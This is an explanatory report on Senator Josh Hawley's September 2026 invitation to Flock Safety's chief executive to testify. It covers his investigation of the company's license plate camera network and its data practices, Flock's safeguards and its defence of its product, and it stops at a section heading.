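# Josh Hawley's September 2026 call for Flock Safety's chief executive to testify before the Senate

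## The invitation of September 18 and what came of it

On September 18, 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, invited Garrett Langley, chief executive of the camera company Flock Safety, to testify before the subcommittee on September 23. Hawley had also invited the heads of three competing companies for the same day. All four declined, and the subcommittee held its hearing without them. Flock answered some of Hawley's questions in a letter.

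The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Always Watching* (2026) gives the hearing's full title as "Always Watching: Flock's Nationwide AI Surveillance Network". The title names only Flock, but invitations went to four companies. *Press Releases*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office, lists Langley; Rick Smith of Axon Enterprise, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras; Greg Brown of Motorola Solutions, which supplies police radios; and Filip Kaliszan of Verkada, which sells internet-connected security cameras.

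Hawley announced the invitations on a Friday, for a hearing the following Wednesday. Verkada replied the same day. *Flock cameras controversy set for Senate hearing* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told Roll Call that Kaliszan could not attend but that the company was providing information to the subcommittee. The other three companies did not respond when Roll Call asked them about the invitation, according to *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026). Five days is short notice for a chief executive, so scheduling conflicts may explain some of the absences, but Langley had known for more than three weeks that the subcommittee wanted answers from him.

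### What Flock's cameras do

Flock is an Atlanta startup that provides automated license plate readers (ALPRs), which are cameras and software that photograph passing vehicles, read their plates and store the time and place. Its customers include local governments and their police departments. Flock has deals with thousands of municipalities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley opens investigation into ‘unprecedented’ scale of Flock surveillance* (2026). A town typically pays for a service, and Flock keeps ownership of the hardware. When Tempe, Arizona, switched off its readers in August 2026 and ended an $80,000 contract, the cameras were to stay in place until Flock removed them, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*.

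When a car passes one of these cameras, the camera photographs it and software turns the picture of the plate into text. AI software also describes the vehicle's make, color, body type, and sometimes a detail such as a roof rack. Police can use that description to look for a car even when no witness caught the plate number, but many cars share a description. Hawley's August letter to Langley, which his office published in *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026), cites a Florida case in which investigators searched the network for a vehicle description and arrested the wrong person.

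The system then compares the plate with a list of stolen and wanted vehicles. If it finds a match, it alerts police. The alert is wrong if the software misread a character or if nobody took a recovered car off the list, and an officer has to notice the mistake before stopping the driver.

Most cars match nothing on the list, but the system still stores their records. The retention period is how long it keeps them before deleting them. Flock used to recommend a default of 30 days. On August 13, 2026, it said it would cut the default to seven days, according to a news report on the brokerage site Webull.

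Police can search the stored records until they are deleted. An officer enters a plate or a description and gives a reason, and an audit log records who searched, when, and the reason given. The officer can search only the department's own cameras or run a network search, which covers other agencies' cameras statewide or nationwide. The Associated Press found, in reporting relayed by Webull, that thousands of agencies can search and share Flock data across jurisdictions.

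Two House Democrats, Garcia and Krishnamoorthi (2025), wrote to Flock a year before Hawley did. They cited a case in which, according to the news site 404 Media, a Texas officer searched license plate cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion.

Flock says its customers own their data and decide who may see it. But officials in Cave Creek, a small Arizona town that dropped Flock on the same day as Tempe, concluded that they could not guarantee residents' privacy once the information had left the town's jurisdiction, Gioino reported. A town can choose which police departments see its data, but it cannot control how they use it.

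Federal agencies can also obtain the data, but the terms are less clear. In the week of the invitation, FBI Director Kash Patel told the full Judiciary Committee that local jurisdictions install the cameras and collect the information, and that the bureau works with them "on a case-by-case basis and not a rolling-access basis", according to Roll Call.

A spokesperson for Verkada, another vendor, told Roll Call that the company runs no nationwide network and that each customer can see only what its own cameras have recorded. If that is right, the hearing's subtitle fits Verkada badly. Cameras that only their owner can search raise questions about that owner, but Hawley's main complaint was about the pooling of customers' records, which his letter described as "a national database that customers can search".

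The alert and the search also affect different people. An alert flags a vehicle that police already want as it passes a camera, while a search covers everyone's past records, including those of drivers whom nobody suspected at the time. Plate readers have been used on toll roads for decades with much less argument. Senator Richard Durbin of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said at the hearing that the number of cameras and the amount of information gathered marked a change from that earlier use.

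### How large the network is

Hawley's letter to Langley put the network at more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states, making more than 20 billion vehicle scans every month. He wrote that the company "boasts" these numbers, so they are Flock's own claims rather than an independent count.

Dividing Hawley's figure for monthly scans by his figure for cameras gives about 167,000 scans per camera per month. That is roughly 5,500 a day, or an average of one car every 16 seconds. Both figures begin with "more than", so the result is approximate, but it is about what one would expect from a camera on a reasonably busy road.

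A scan is one photograph of one passing vehicle, so a car that passes the same camera on the way to and from work produces two. Gioino wrote that the cameras scan "more than 20 billion vehicles a month", a figure that would be more than ten times the number of vehicles on Earth if it counted each vehicle only once. The United States has somewhat fewer than 300 million registered vehicles. If Flock's cameras photographed all of them, 20 billion scans would average about 70 per vehicle per month, or a little over two a day.

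This average is rough, since a commuter in a city full of cameras may be recorded several times a day and a farmer in a sparsely populated county almost never. But it is a better guide to privacy than the 20 billion total. An officer can learn very little about a driver from two or three sightings in a month, but seventy, each with a time and a place, begin to show where the driver works and sleeps.

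The retention period determines how many of these records police can search at once. If every customer kept records for 30 days, the system would hold about 20 billion at any moment. At seven days, it would hold a little under 5 billion. The cut Flock announced in August would therefore reduce the number of searchable records by about three quarters if customers adopt the new default.

### What an invitation from a subcommittee means

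Senate committees do much of their work through subcommittees, small panels of senators that each handle part of the committee's subject. The Judiciary Committee covers the courts, federal criminal law and civil liberties, and this subcommittee covers crime and terrorism. It can investigate, question people in public and do preparatory work for a bill, but it cannot make law on its own.

The chair comes from the majority party and decides what the panel looks into, when it meets and, for the most part, which witnesses it hears. Durbin is the ranking member, the panel's senior senator from the minority party. The ranking member leads the minority's questioning and usually has a say in choosing some of the witnesses.

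Hawley sent the four men invitations to testify, which they could decline without legal penalty. A subpoena, by contrast, is a formal order to appear or hand over documents, and the Senate can enforce it. The headline of Fox News' *Flock CEO, tech rivals called to testify before senators* (2026) sounds more like an order, but the article also says the four men were "invited".

Hawley's earlier letters had no more legal force than the invitation. His office announced that he was "demanding" answers from Langley, but the letter itself reads "please produce all documents and information specified in the attached annex". Hawley chose the deadline himself, and missing it carried no penalty.

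The pressure to accept an invitation comes mostly from what might follow a refusal. In September 2025 James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, invited the heads of the online platforms Twitch, Steam, Reddit and Discord to a hearing on online radicalization. Attendance was voluntary, but PocketGamer.biz, in *US Congress calls on Twitch, Steam, Reddit, and Discord CEOs to testify* (2025), noted that a refusal could lead to subpoenas. Executives may also be embarrassed to miss a hearing with their company's name in the title. Langley did not come to Washington despite both pressures. Hawley had a similar experience that fall with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whom he invited to a hearing on AI cyberattacks held by another panel he chairs. According to Hawley's office, Altman did not respond.

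### From letter to bill in five weeks

The invitation was the third of Hawley's steps against the industry, and the whole sequence took 35 days.

- **August 26.** Hawley wrote to Langley, opened an investigation into how Flock collects, keeps and shares data, and asked for documents by September 8. A Flock spokesperson told reporters that the company intended to cooperate.
- **September 2.** Hawley wrote to the chief executives of Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada. In the letter to Axon, Hawley (2026) set a deadline of September 16. His office made the three letters public on September 3, in *Hawley Expands Investigation into Surveillance Cameras, Warns Flock Competitors* (2026).
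- **September 18.** Hawley invited all four executives to testify.
- **September 23.** The subcommittee held the hearing, with outside experts and a woman whom Florida police had wrongly arrested as its witnesses.
- **September 30.** CBS News, in *Sen. Josh Hawley introduces bill aimed at stopping abuse of Flock cameras* (2026), reported that Hawley was unveiling legislation. His office's own announcement was that he *will* introduce it, under the name Stop Flock Abuse Act.

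The invitation went out ten days after Flock's deadline and two days after the one for its competitors. By then Hawley had already decided on part of the remedy. In *Why I Am Investigating Flock*, an op-ed published two days after he opened the investigation, he listed his questions for the company and said he hoped it would resolve them. Even if it did, he wrote, Congress "should write protections into law", because such rules have to cover every company and outlast today's chief executives. Langley's testimony could have changed what went into a bill but was unlikely to change Hawley's desire for one.

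In the week of the invitation, two other senators, Democrats Adam Schiff of California and Ron Wyden of Oregon, wrote to Langley to ask what Flock does to prevent misuse. In the week of the hearing, Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, wrote to the Justice Department about abuse of plate-reader data.

### The public mood

Civil liberties groups had objected to Flock long before Hawley's investigation. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote that his organization had warned for several years that the company was building a "dangerous nationwide mass-surveillance infrastructure". In the summer of 2026, news reports that police officers had used the cameras to follow former partners set off broader criticism, as Semafor described in *Politicians criticize Flock cameras ahead of midterms* (2026). Axios, in *Scoop* (2026),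 called Hawley's investigation the highest level of backlash up to that point.

The cameras soon became a campaign issue for the November elections. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for Senate in Michigan, posted a video set to the 1980s song "Somebody's Watching Me" that tied his Republican opponent to the cameras, according to Axios' *Flock camera backlash adds fuel to midterm anti-AI frenzy* (2026). Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, promised a bill to stop Flock. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said the cameras were "out of control", the television station KTNV reported.

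Some towns acted without waiting for Congress. The Associated Press counted more than 50 agencies or communities that had canceled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched off cameras during 2026. DeFlock, a group that campaigns against the cameras, put the number of cities moving to cancel or reject contracts at more than 90 by late August. Both numbers are small compared with the thousands of municipalities that have signed with Flock. Tempe left even though its monthly audits had found no misuse and its police had used the cameras to help solve crimes. Mayor Corey Woods said "the risk of misuse is too great".

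Polling offers only limited evidence of public opposition to Flock. The progressive polling group Data for Progress found in August that 41 percent of respondents had an unfavorable view of Flock cameras, Roll Call reported, a large minority for a product that few Americans could have named a few years earlier. Roll Call gives no figure for favorable views, so the other 59 percent may include many people who like the cameras and many who had never heard of them. Unfavorable views were about equally common among Democrats (40 percent) and Republicans (39 percent), so a Republican chairman who challenged Flock was unlikely to offend his own voters more than Democratic ones.

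## The questions Hawley put to Flock

Twice in three days, Hawley explained why he was investigating Flock, first in his August 26 letter to Langley and then in an op-ed for the conservative news site The Daily Wire. He attached an annex to the letter with ten written questions and twelve requests for documents. He complained in the letter, in general terms, that Americans do not know who can see their data, but in the annex he asked about details such as what an officer has to type before a search will run.

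### Hawley's case against the network

In the letter, which his office published, Senator Josh Hawley wrote that most of the drivers in Flock's database did nothing wrong. Police have always been free to follow a suspect's car, but they need a suspect and an available officer to do it. Flock's cameras record everyone, and police can pick out the suspect weeks later. Hawley contrasted this with "discrete local investigations" and cited the Supreme Court's view that a comprehensive record of a person's past movements is different in kind from ordinary observation in public.

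His other main point was that nobody had set rules for such a database. Congress "never authorized the network your industry has built", he told Langley, and in practice the only safeguards are the company's internal policies, which Flock can rewrite. Hawley thought Flock had a motive to do so, because investors who value a company at $8.3 billion expect it to find new ways to make money.

This argument does not depend on Flock having done anything wrong. Even if the company followed excellent policies, it would still be deciding for itself how much police could learn about people who never agreed to its terms. Hawley wrote in the op-ed, "I don't know if Flock has broken the law". He said that older statutes might apply to the data and that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, should limit its use, but that both questions were unsettled. His office went a little further,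 introducing the op-ed by saying that Flock's data collection "potentially violates existing laws".

Hawley cited a precedent from 1761, when the Boston lawyer James Otis challenged writs of assistance in court. The writs let British customs officers search almost anywhere for smuggled goods, without naming a place or a suspect. Otis lost, but John Adams later said that American independence was born "then and there". Hawley stressed that Otis did not object to law enforcement or to searches as such, only to open-ended authority without rules.

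The comparison works best for network searches, because an officer who can look up any car in the country by typing a word or two has something like the customs officer's discretion. The comparison works less well for the cameras themselves, since the writs let officers into private buildings and Flock photographs cars on public roads. Patel, the FBI director, relied on that difference when he told the Judiciary Committee that plate readers collect "basically publicly available information", according to Roll Call.

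Hawley's line about Congress is also weaker than it sounds. Companies can sell cameras and towns can buy them without permission from Congress. Flock's policies are also not quite the only safeguard, because some states have their own laws. New Hampshire has for years required police to delete most plate records within three minutes. But Congress has passed no law written for these networks, and a state law does little for a driver whose records are held in another state, so the narrower complaint is enough to justify an investigation.

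Hawley wrote in the op-ed that the cameras can help police recover stolen cars, find missing children and catch fleeing criminals, and that he wants police to have such tools. He did not propose getting rid of the cameras. He also came to the subject from a wider interest in what companies do with personal data. Two weeks before he wrote to Langley, he held a hearing on surveillance pricing, in which sellers use what they know about a customer to set that customer's price.

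### Who can search, and for what reason

Hawley called his ten questions interrogatories, a term for written questions that the other side in a civil lawsuit has to answer, though Langley did not have to answer these. A week later, Hawley (2026) put the same ten questions to Axon. He instructed the company to give its grounds for declining any question and, if it lacked the information to answer one, to describe how it had tried to get it.

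Hawley first asked under what conditions a customer can search vehicle records statewide or nationwide, and whether Flock turns these features on by default. The default may matter more than the feature itself, because a town council that must turn on national sharing has to consider it first, while a town that gets it automatically may first learn of it from a reporter. A full answer would show how much of what Hawley called a national database exists because towns chose to share their records.

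He then asked about the reason an officer must give for a search. He wanted to know whether the system checks it against any outside record, whether a supervisor has to approve it, and whether the search will go ahead if the officer leaves the field blank or enters generic text "such as 'investigation'". Hawley had in mind a Milwaukee case in which prosecutors say a police officer typed that word every time he looked up his girlfriend's plate. If the system accepts any text, the audit log still shows who searched and when, but an auditor would have to go back to the case files to tell a murder inquiry from a search made for personal reasons.

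Hawley also asked Flock to describe every limit it places on the purpose of a search. He asked whether the company had assessed if users could get around those limits, and what it found. Senator Wyden had already found that users could easily bypass the software filters Flock had described, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers call for FTC probe into Flock Safety*. A filter that depends on the officer's stated reason won't stop an officer who gives a false one. Hawley could compare any assessment by Flock with Wyden's finding, and learning that Flock had never made one would also be useful.

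Hawley asked whether Flock requires every user to log in with multi-factor authentication, meaning a password plus a second proof such as a code sent to a phone, and, if it had not always done so, when it started. Without a second proof, anyone who steals or buys a police officer's password can search as that officer, and the audit log will show the officer's name. Whittaker (2025), in *Lawmakers say stolen police logins are exposing Flock surveillance cameras to hackers*, reported that Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi had asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to examine why Flock did not enforce multi-factor authentication. The date Hawley asked for would show how long a stolen password alone was enough to get in.

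### What the database holds and for how long

Hawley asked Flock for its current default retention period for each kind of data, the date of and reason for every change to those defaults since the start of 2021, the longest period a customer may choose, and whether customers need the company's approval to exceed the default. He also asked how many customers keep data for longer than the default.

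That last number would determine how much Flock's cut from 30 days to seven reduces the records it stores. If customers with half of the cameras stayed at 30 days, the system would hold about 12 billion records at any moment, a reduction of less than 40 percent instead of three quarters.

Hawley asked the company to list everything its devices capture, including video, audio, wireless signals and biometric identifiers, which are physical traits, such as a face, that can identify a person. Wireless signals from a phone or car stereo could identify that device even if the camera missed the car's plate. He also asked when the company began capturing each kind of data and whether customers can decline it.

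Some of the answer was already public. Figueroa (2026) reported in *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network* that Flock's cameras record bumper stickers as well as plates and can capture images of people. The start dates would have been newer information. Stanley (2025) argued in *Flock’s Aggressive Expansions Go Far Beyond Simple Driver Surveillance* that mass surveillance always grows beyond its first justification and that Flock's system was doing so in several directions. A dated list of every new kind of data would test that claim well, and would also show whether towns that signed up for a plate reader later got something else without being asked.

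Hawley also asked whether Flock can track individuals biometrically and what "physical or technical limitations" prevent or restrict it. The question about limitations matters because a company can truthfully reply that it does not track faces even if its cameras could do so after a software update. If only a policy prevents this, the company can drop the policy, which is Hawley's general complaint about Flock.

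He also asked whether the company links its records to outside sources, such as public records or data brokers, which are firms that buy and sell personal information. A plate number does not identify a driver by itself, but matching it to a name, an address and a list of relatives ties the car's record to a person. Hawley also asked whether the company had ever "ingested, licensed, evaluated, or tested" data from a security breach. That wording is broad enough that a firm that tried out stolen data and decided against using it would still have to answer yes.

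### How often things go wrong

Hawley asked for the number of confirmed cases of misuse in each year since 2021, and whether the company, the customer or a third party first noticed each case. Flock has presented its audit tools as a safeguard, so knowing who noticed the misuse would be more useful than knowing the number of cases. In the Milwaukee case, a private citizen found the searches by looking up his own plate on a public website. If most cases were found that way, many more have probably gone unnoticed.

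A low total from Flock would be weak evidence that misuse is rare, because Hawley asked only about confirmed misuse that the company knew of. A company that never looked for misuse could truthfully report a small number, and according to Biometric Update, Wyden found that Flock did not audit how customers used its network.

On accuracy, Hawley asked how often the system identifies a vehicle completely and attributes it correctly, what testing produced that figure, and how often alerts later turn out to be wrong. He was right to specify the measure, because a vendor could advertise its accuracy on single characters, which is higher than its accuracy on whole plates. If software reads each character correctly 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will read all seven characters of a plate correctly only about 93 percent of the time (0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93). Even a perfect reading leads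 to the wrong car if the system assigns the plate to the wrong state.

The error rate of alerts is a separate measure, and it can be high even when the software misreads few plates. Suppose 100,000 cars pass a camera and ten of them are stolen. If the software mistakes the plate of one in every 5,000 of the other cars for a plate on the list, it produces about 20 false alerts alongside ten correct ones. Two thirds of the alerts are wrong, although the software handled more than 99.9 percent of the cars correctly. So a figure like the one Hawley cited from a California police department, where 71 percent of alerts were wrong, does not by itself contradict a company's claim to high accuracy, but the error rate of alerts is what an officer needs when deciding whether to draw a gun at a traffic stop.

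### The twelve requests for documents

Surprisingly, Hawley did not use any of his ten questions to ask whether Flock sells driver data or which federal agencies have access to it. He told Langley that Americans demand a full accounting of how their driver data is "stored or sold", and in the op-ed he asked who, if anyone, was buying it. Biometric Update lists four federal agencies that have had access, including Customs and Border Protection and the Secret Service. Hawley left both subjects to the document requests, where he asked for everything about sharing with federal agencies, foreign governments, private entities and data brokers.

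Many of the other requests ask for the paperwork behind the questions:

- **Access and searches.** How agencies gain access and whether the company has waived its own conditions; who can search, and how far a search reaches by default; what reason an officer must give, whether any search needs a warrant, and whether anyone can alter the audit records.
- **Storage and security.** Retention schedules and proof of deletion; stolen logins, exposed camera feeds and access by staff or contractors outside the United States.
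- **Failures.** Internal investigations of misuse and notices to the people affected; accuracy tests, what the company told customers about accuracy, and every stop or arrest of someone whom the system had misidentified.
- **Cameras in the street.** Where they go, what the public hears beforehand, and who can stop them from recording.
- **Other data.** Audio, video, biometrics, purchased records, and any use of customers' data to train the company's AI models.
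- **Money.** Contracts and price lists, free or discounted equipment, investors with more than five percent of any class of shares, lobbying and political contributions.

Hawley probably asked about foreign staff because of reports, which he mentioned in the op-ed, that Flock used gig workers in the Philippines to classify what its cameras captured. His request about storage also covers "derived data", such as the numerical descriptions that AI software computes from a picture. A company could delete the photograph on schedule but keep those descriptions, which might still be enough to recognize the car.

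Hawley asked which federal grant programs Flock's customers had used to pay for cameras and how the company had helped them apply. The answers could complicate his own argument. If federal grants bought a large share of the network, Congress helped pay for it, even if no member ever voted on a national camera system. That would make the lack of federal rules harder to excuse, but it would also weaken the claim that Congress had no part in building the network.

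Hawley asked for documents from January 1, 2021, onward. He defined documents to include drafts, source code, board minutes and disappearing messages on apps such as Signal, as well as files held by outside firms, such as cloud providers, if Flock can get them. Flock had until September 8 to respond, eight working days after the letter arrived.

No company could meet that deadline in full. Flock has thousands of government customers, and Hawley wanted every contract with each of them. Congressional investigators often ask for everything and then negotiate, and he invited companies to call his office about the scope. The ten questions were easier to answer. Flock should know its default retention period, its rules for network searches and when, if ever, it made multi-factor authentication mandatory, and could have answered those questions in an afternoon. Accuracy figures and a yearly count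 of misuse would take longer if nobody had been keeping them, but Hawley had asked the company to tell him if that was the case.

### The letters to Flock's competitors

The September 2 letters to Axon and Motorola Solutions are nearly identical, and the annex to Axon's letter has the same ten questions and twelve requests as Flock's. The three competitors had until September 16 to respond, a day longer than Flock had received. The changes to the annex are small. For example, *Senate Republican investigates Flock cameras* (Solender, 2026) quotes a request about misuse of "Flock systems", which in the Axon version is "your company's systems or data".

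More tellingly, Hawley gave Axon and Motorola no figures about their own networks and no examples of misuse or error involving their own products. Instead, after the words "Taking Flock alone", he repeated Flock's camera count, its monthly scans and the incidents he had described to Langley. He replaced Flock's valuation with a reference to the "multi-billion-dollar valuations" common in the industry. He also dropped a sentence about Americans keeping their privacy when they drive to work or church, and added one about "little-known corporations" with intimate knowledge of people's lives, though Motorola is well known.

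Hawley suspected Flock's competitors of similar problems because they sell similar equipment. That is a fair reason to ask questions, but it is weak support for telling Axon that its network intrudes "on the privacy of all Americans". Verkada says it has no national network, so it could easily answer the question about nationwide searches.

Sending all four companies the same questions did have an advantage. If all four had answered in full, the subcommittee could have compared their retention periods, error rates and search rules. The comparison would have shown which of Flock's practices were normal for the industry, and anyone drafting a law for every vendor would need to know that.

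All of these are written questions. Neither the summary of the September 18 invitation from Senator Josh Hawley's office nor the news coverage of it includes a separate list for Langley to answer in person. Hawley told Fox News only that he wanted to determine "WHO has access" to Americans' data and what the companies were doing with it. Figueroa reported that Hawley described the hearing's purpose just as broadly when it took place, saying he wanted to find out what was going on with a surveillance network that seemed to stretch from coast to coast. Senators do not have to show a witness their questions in advance, and each can ask about anything, so the annex is the best available guide to what they would have asked Langley.

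## Flock's answer and its case for the cameras

Flock sent Hawley a letter, but Langley did not answer the senator's questions in person. The public account of the letter comes from a few sentences in two press releases by Hawley's office. According to the releases, Flock gave "some answers", agreed that Congress needs to create a federal framework for the technology, and acknowledged adding guardrails to its products. Hawley's office did not say which of the ten questions Flock had answered.

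### How the four companies replied

When Hawley opened the investigation, Flock spokesperson Paris Lewbel told Axios, "We will be responding directly to the questions raised." Within four weeks, Langley had declined the invitation to testify. Neither Hawley's office nor Roll Call reported a reason.

Hawley's office says all four chief executives declined, but Verkada told Roll Call that Kaliszan could not attend and that the company was supplying information. Verkada also had good reason to stress that it runs no national network, because the hearing was named after a competitor's network. Hawley's office mentions written answers only from Flock, so it is unclear what Verkada supplied or whether Hawley found it useful.

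Only Hawley has said that the chief executives of Axon and Motorola Solutions declined, as neither company responded to Roll Call. Nobody has disputed his account, and neither man came. Hawley's office has not said whether either company answered the September 2 letters.

### What Flock conceded in the letter

Hawley did not ask in any of his ten questions whether Flock wanted a federal law, so the company's support for a "federal framework" answered none of them. This was also an easy concession. Five states had passed laws on plate readers by April 2026, according to Augusta CEO's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026), and Flock, which sells in 49 states, might prefer one set of rules. A federal law would also bind Axon and Motorola Solutions.

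A "framework" could require anything from a case number to a warrant, and these would affect Flock's customers very differently. Langley's public proposals have been closer to requiring a case number. According to *Too Little, Too Late*, by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, he told the BBC that privacy groups were right to want police to have an active case number before they search, and that "it should be required". He also wanted states to mandate audits and tools that detect unusual searches, the Missouri television station KQ2 reported.

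Langley had already announced most of the guardrails on August 13, thirteen days before Hawley first wrote to him, in a company blog post titled *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (2026).

### The safeguards of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, Flock gave police departments the option of requiring a case code, a number that ties each search to a particular investigation. In August it paused pilot programs that had let Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, both part of the Department of Homeland Security, use its system. Flock said the programs were meant to fight human trafficking and fentanyl distribution. Later that year, Senator Wyden wrote that Flock had deceived local police by assuring them it gave the Department of Homeland Security no access.

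On August 25, Langley wrote in Flock Safety's *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), "We clearly communicated poorly." He added that the company had not built the separate permissions for federal users needed to make searches comply with local rules. The second admission is more serious, because a town with a strict policy on immigration enforcement could still have had no software setting to apply it to a federal agent.

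Flock released its next safeguard, Audit Assistance, on April 16, 2026. It continuously monitors searches and flags patterns that are unusual for the agency. One example, which Kantra (2026) described on the consumer technology site Techlicious, is an officer searching for the same plate under several case numbers. A supervisor then reviews the flagged searches. More than a third of Flock's customers had adopted the tool by mid-August.

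In the August 13 post, Langley made several of these options compulsory and added new ones. All police customers must adopt Audit Assistance and case codes by the end of 2026. If an officer's searches meet Flock's criteria for abnormal behavior, the system will lock the officer out until an administrator investigates. Officers can skip the case code in an emergency, but the system will flag every such search for review.

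Towns will also be able to filter outside searches by offense. A city could let its neighbors search its cameras for a stolen car or a missing person but block searches for immigration enforcement. This fixes part of what went wrong in 2025, but the filter works only if the searching officer names the real offense.

The best-known change cuts the default retention period from 30 days to seven, but existing customers keep their current period until they decide to change it. The three-quarters drop in stored records would therefore come only as thousands of towns switch, one at a time. As an incentive, Flock is offering Evidence Mode free to those that switch to seven days. This feature lets a detective move records relevant to an active case into separate storage before the system deletes them.

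Langley justified the shorter period with Flock's finding that more than 90 percent of police searches without a full plate number are run within a week. The figure excludes searches for a complete plate number, which may reach further back. The finding is still a good argument for seven days, though it is slightly awkward for Flock because the company's default had been 30 days since it started nine years earlier.

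### How well the safeguards are likely to work

Requiring a case code stops officers from entering only "investigation", but an officer can still copy the number of a real, unrelated case. The ACLU objected that requiring a reason for each search had already failed to prevent abuse. Audit Assistance should catch some of these officers, because someone who tracks a former partner for months leaves a pattern. But an officer who only wants to know where a former partner parked last night needs just one search, which looks like ordinary work if the code is plausible.

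Flock's best evidence that its auditing catches misuse comes from Georgia. In the week of the August announcement, the Bibb County sheriff's office arrested three former deputies accused of tracking people they knew personally, and the sheriff credited Audit Assistance with uncovering them. The Associated Press article *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that the Savannah police department fired six employees that same week over misuse it had learned of through Flock's audit function, which was then voluntary. The ACLU pointed out that nobody can tell from the arrests whether the tool catches 95 percent of offenders or 5 percent, and asked for an independent evaluation. That request seems reasonable, and Flock could meet it by planting fake improper searches and counting how many the tool flags.

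*Clocking Flock*, an article in the trade magazine Security Management, noted that many of the new features will work only if customers enforce them. Flock can lock an officer out, but an administrator in the same police department decides whether to let the officer back in.

Agencies used to have to include the reason for each search in audit records exported from their public transparency portals. Flock Safety now lets them publish the reason, the case number, both or neither. The company explained that officers sometimes type sensitive details of open investigations into the reason field, which is a fair concern. But if an agency removes both fields, the public cannot tell which of the listed searches were improper. Langley wrote that more than 1,500 agencies have a portal, and he urged the rest to set one up.

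Flock made multi-factor authentication compulsory at the start of August 2026. Biometric Update reported that less than a year earlier, the company had confirmed to Congress that it did not require this. Flock also started a program for outside researchers to report security weaknesses. It had hired a security firm, Bishop Fox, to test its products, and Langley promised to publish a summary of the results in September.

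Flock published a summary of Bishop Fox's tests, but it did little to answer the company's critics. Van Pelt (2026), in *Flock now says it got hacked mere weeks before Bishop Fox arrived*, complained that Flock had not released the findings themselves. In a letter dated September 25, three days after the summary appeared, Flock's lawyers wrote that someone had used an exposed access key to enter its system and obtain confidential data. By van Pelt's account, this happened weeks before Bishop Fox began its tests. Flock had written in the summary that nobody accessed customer data, which could be true of the tests but still mislead readers about the year as a whole. The summary appeared about September 22, the day before the hearing, so senators who relied on it would not have known of the breach.

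### The August post set against Hawley's questions

The August 13 post gives a rough idea of what Flock could have told Hawley by repeating what it had already published. In it, Langley had fully answered one of Hawley's ten questions and partly answered five.

| Hawley's question | What Langley had published | What was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Network searches | Partly: customers choose whom they share with | Whether wide searches are on by default |
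| 2. Retention | Partly: 30 days, then seven from August 2026 | The longest period allowed; how many customers exceed the default |
| 3. Confirmed misuse | No: only a mention of several arrests | Yearly totals and who noticed each case |
| 4. Reason for a search | Partly: a case code, with an emergency bypass | Whether the system checks the code against police records |
| 5. Limits on purpose | Partly: towns can filter by offense | Any test of whether users can get around the limits |
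| 6. Accuracy | Partly: fewer than nine reported errors per million alerts | Accuracy on whole plates and the testing behind it |
| 7. Data captured | No | A full list, with start dates |
| 8. Outside data sources | No | Any links to data brokers or breached data |
| 9. Multi-factor authentication | Yes: compulsory since early August 2026 | Nothing |
| 10. Biometric tracking | No | Whether the system can do it and what prevents it |

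The accuracy figure counts only errors that people reported, so it may miss cases where an officer sees that an alert is wrong and drives on. Langley said the software gives each reading a confidence score, matches both the plate and the issuing state against the list, and filters out doubtful readings before it sends an alert. He called an alert "a lead, not a conclusion", which an officer has to confirm by looking at the plate.

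Flock's letter to Hawley may have gone well beyond the post. But the two points his office publicized, the framework and the guardrails, did not include information that only Flock had, such as the yearly count of misuse or the number of customers who keep records longer than the default. If Flock had supplied either figure, Hawley would have had an obvious reason to mention it.

### Rules instead of a ban

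Flock's first defense, as Langley wrote, is that customers own the data and decide who may see it and how long to keep it. On this view, thousands of police departments have agreed to help one another, each answerable to a mayor, council or sheriff whom local voters can remove, and there is no national database in the sense Hawley meant. Langley long used this argument to explain why Flock did not impose stricter rules. "I don't know if I should be making these decisions," he told the BBC, describing his earlier view of retention periods.

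This argument is stronger than Flock's critics usually acknowledge. Hawley complained that a private company's policies were the only safeguard for millions of drivers, and it would be odd to fix that by having the company write more of them. An elected council has a stronger claim than the company does to decide how its police work. The argument is weaker for drivers from out of town, who have no vote there, and a network that covers 49 states records a great many of them. The 2025 pilots also showed that customers cannot control access if the company does not tell them who has it.

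Langley has since moved away from that position. In an interview quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said he had hoped that state and local lawmakers would make Flock's optional safeguards compulsory, and that when they did not, the company decided to "just move faster". Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project welcomed the change but asked what had taken Flock so long. He thought it backward to rely on one company for protections that the law should require everywhere. Despite his criticism, Isaacs agrees with Langley that legislators should set the rules.

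The second part of the defense concerns misuse, which Langley called "completely unacceptable", KQ2 reported. He argued that guardrails built into the technology can help. Police officers looked people up for private reasons long before Flock existed. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Rankin and Lauer that anyone with policing experience could have foreseen such "curiosity searches", and that the FBI's own criminal justice databases had the same problem. Few people concluded that police should give up those databases. A searchable system even has an advantage over older methods, because it records the name of an officer who searches for his former wife's plate and the time he did it, whereas following her in a patrol car may leave no record.

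On Fox News in late August, Langley compared the cameras to cars, which governments regulate. Drivers misuse cars every day, and governments have responded with licenses, speed limits and prosecutions rather than a ban. The comparison has some force as a reply to towns that have switched their cameras off, but less as a reply to Hawley, who never proposed a ban. It also helps Hawley's case in one respect, because legislatures wrote the traffic laws instead of leaving them to carmakers.

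Langley once called the DeFlock campaigners "terrorists" and later apologized. By late August he was answering politicians directly on X. When Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, accused Flock of endangering Fourth Amendment rights, Langley replied, "We believe in the constitution at Flock", according to Semafor.

### Support from police and the FBI

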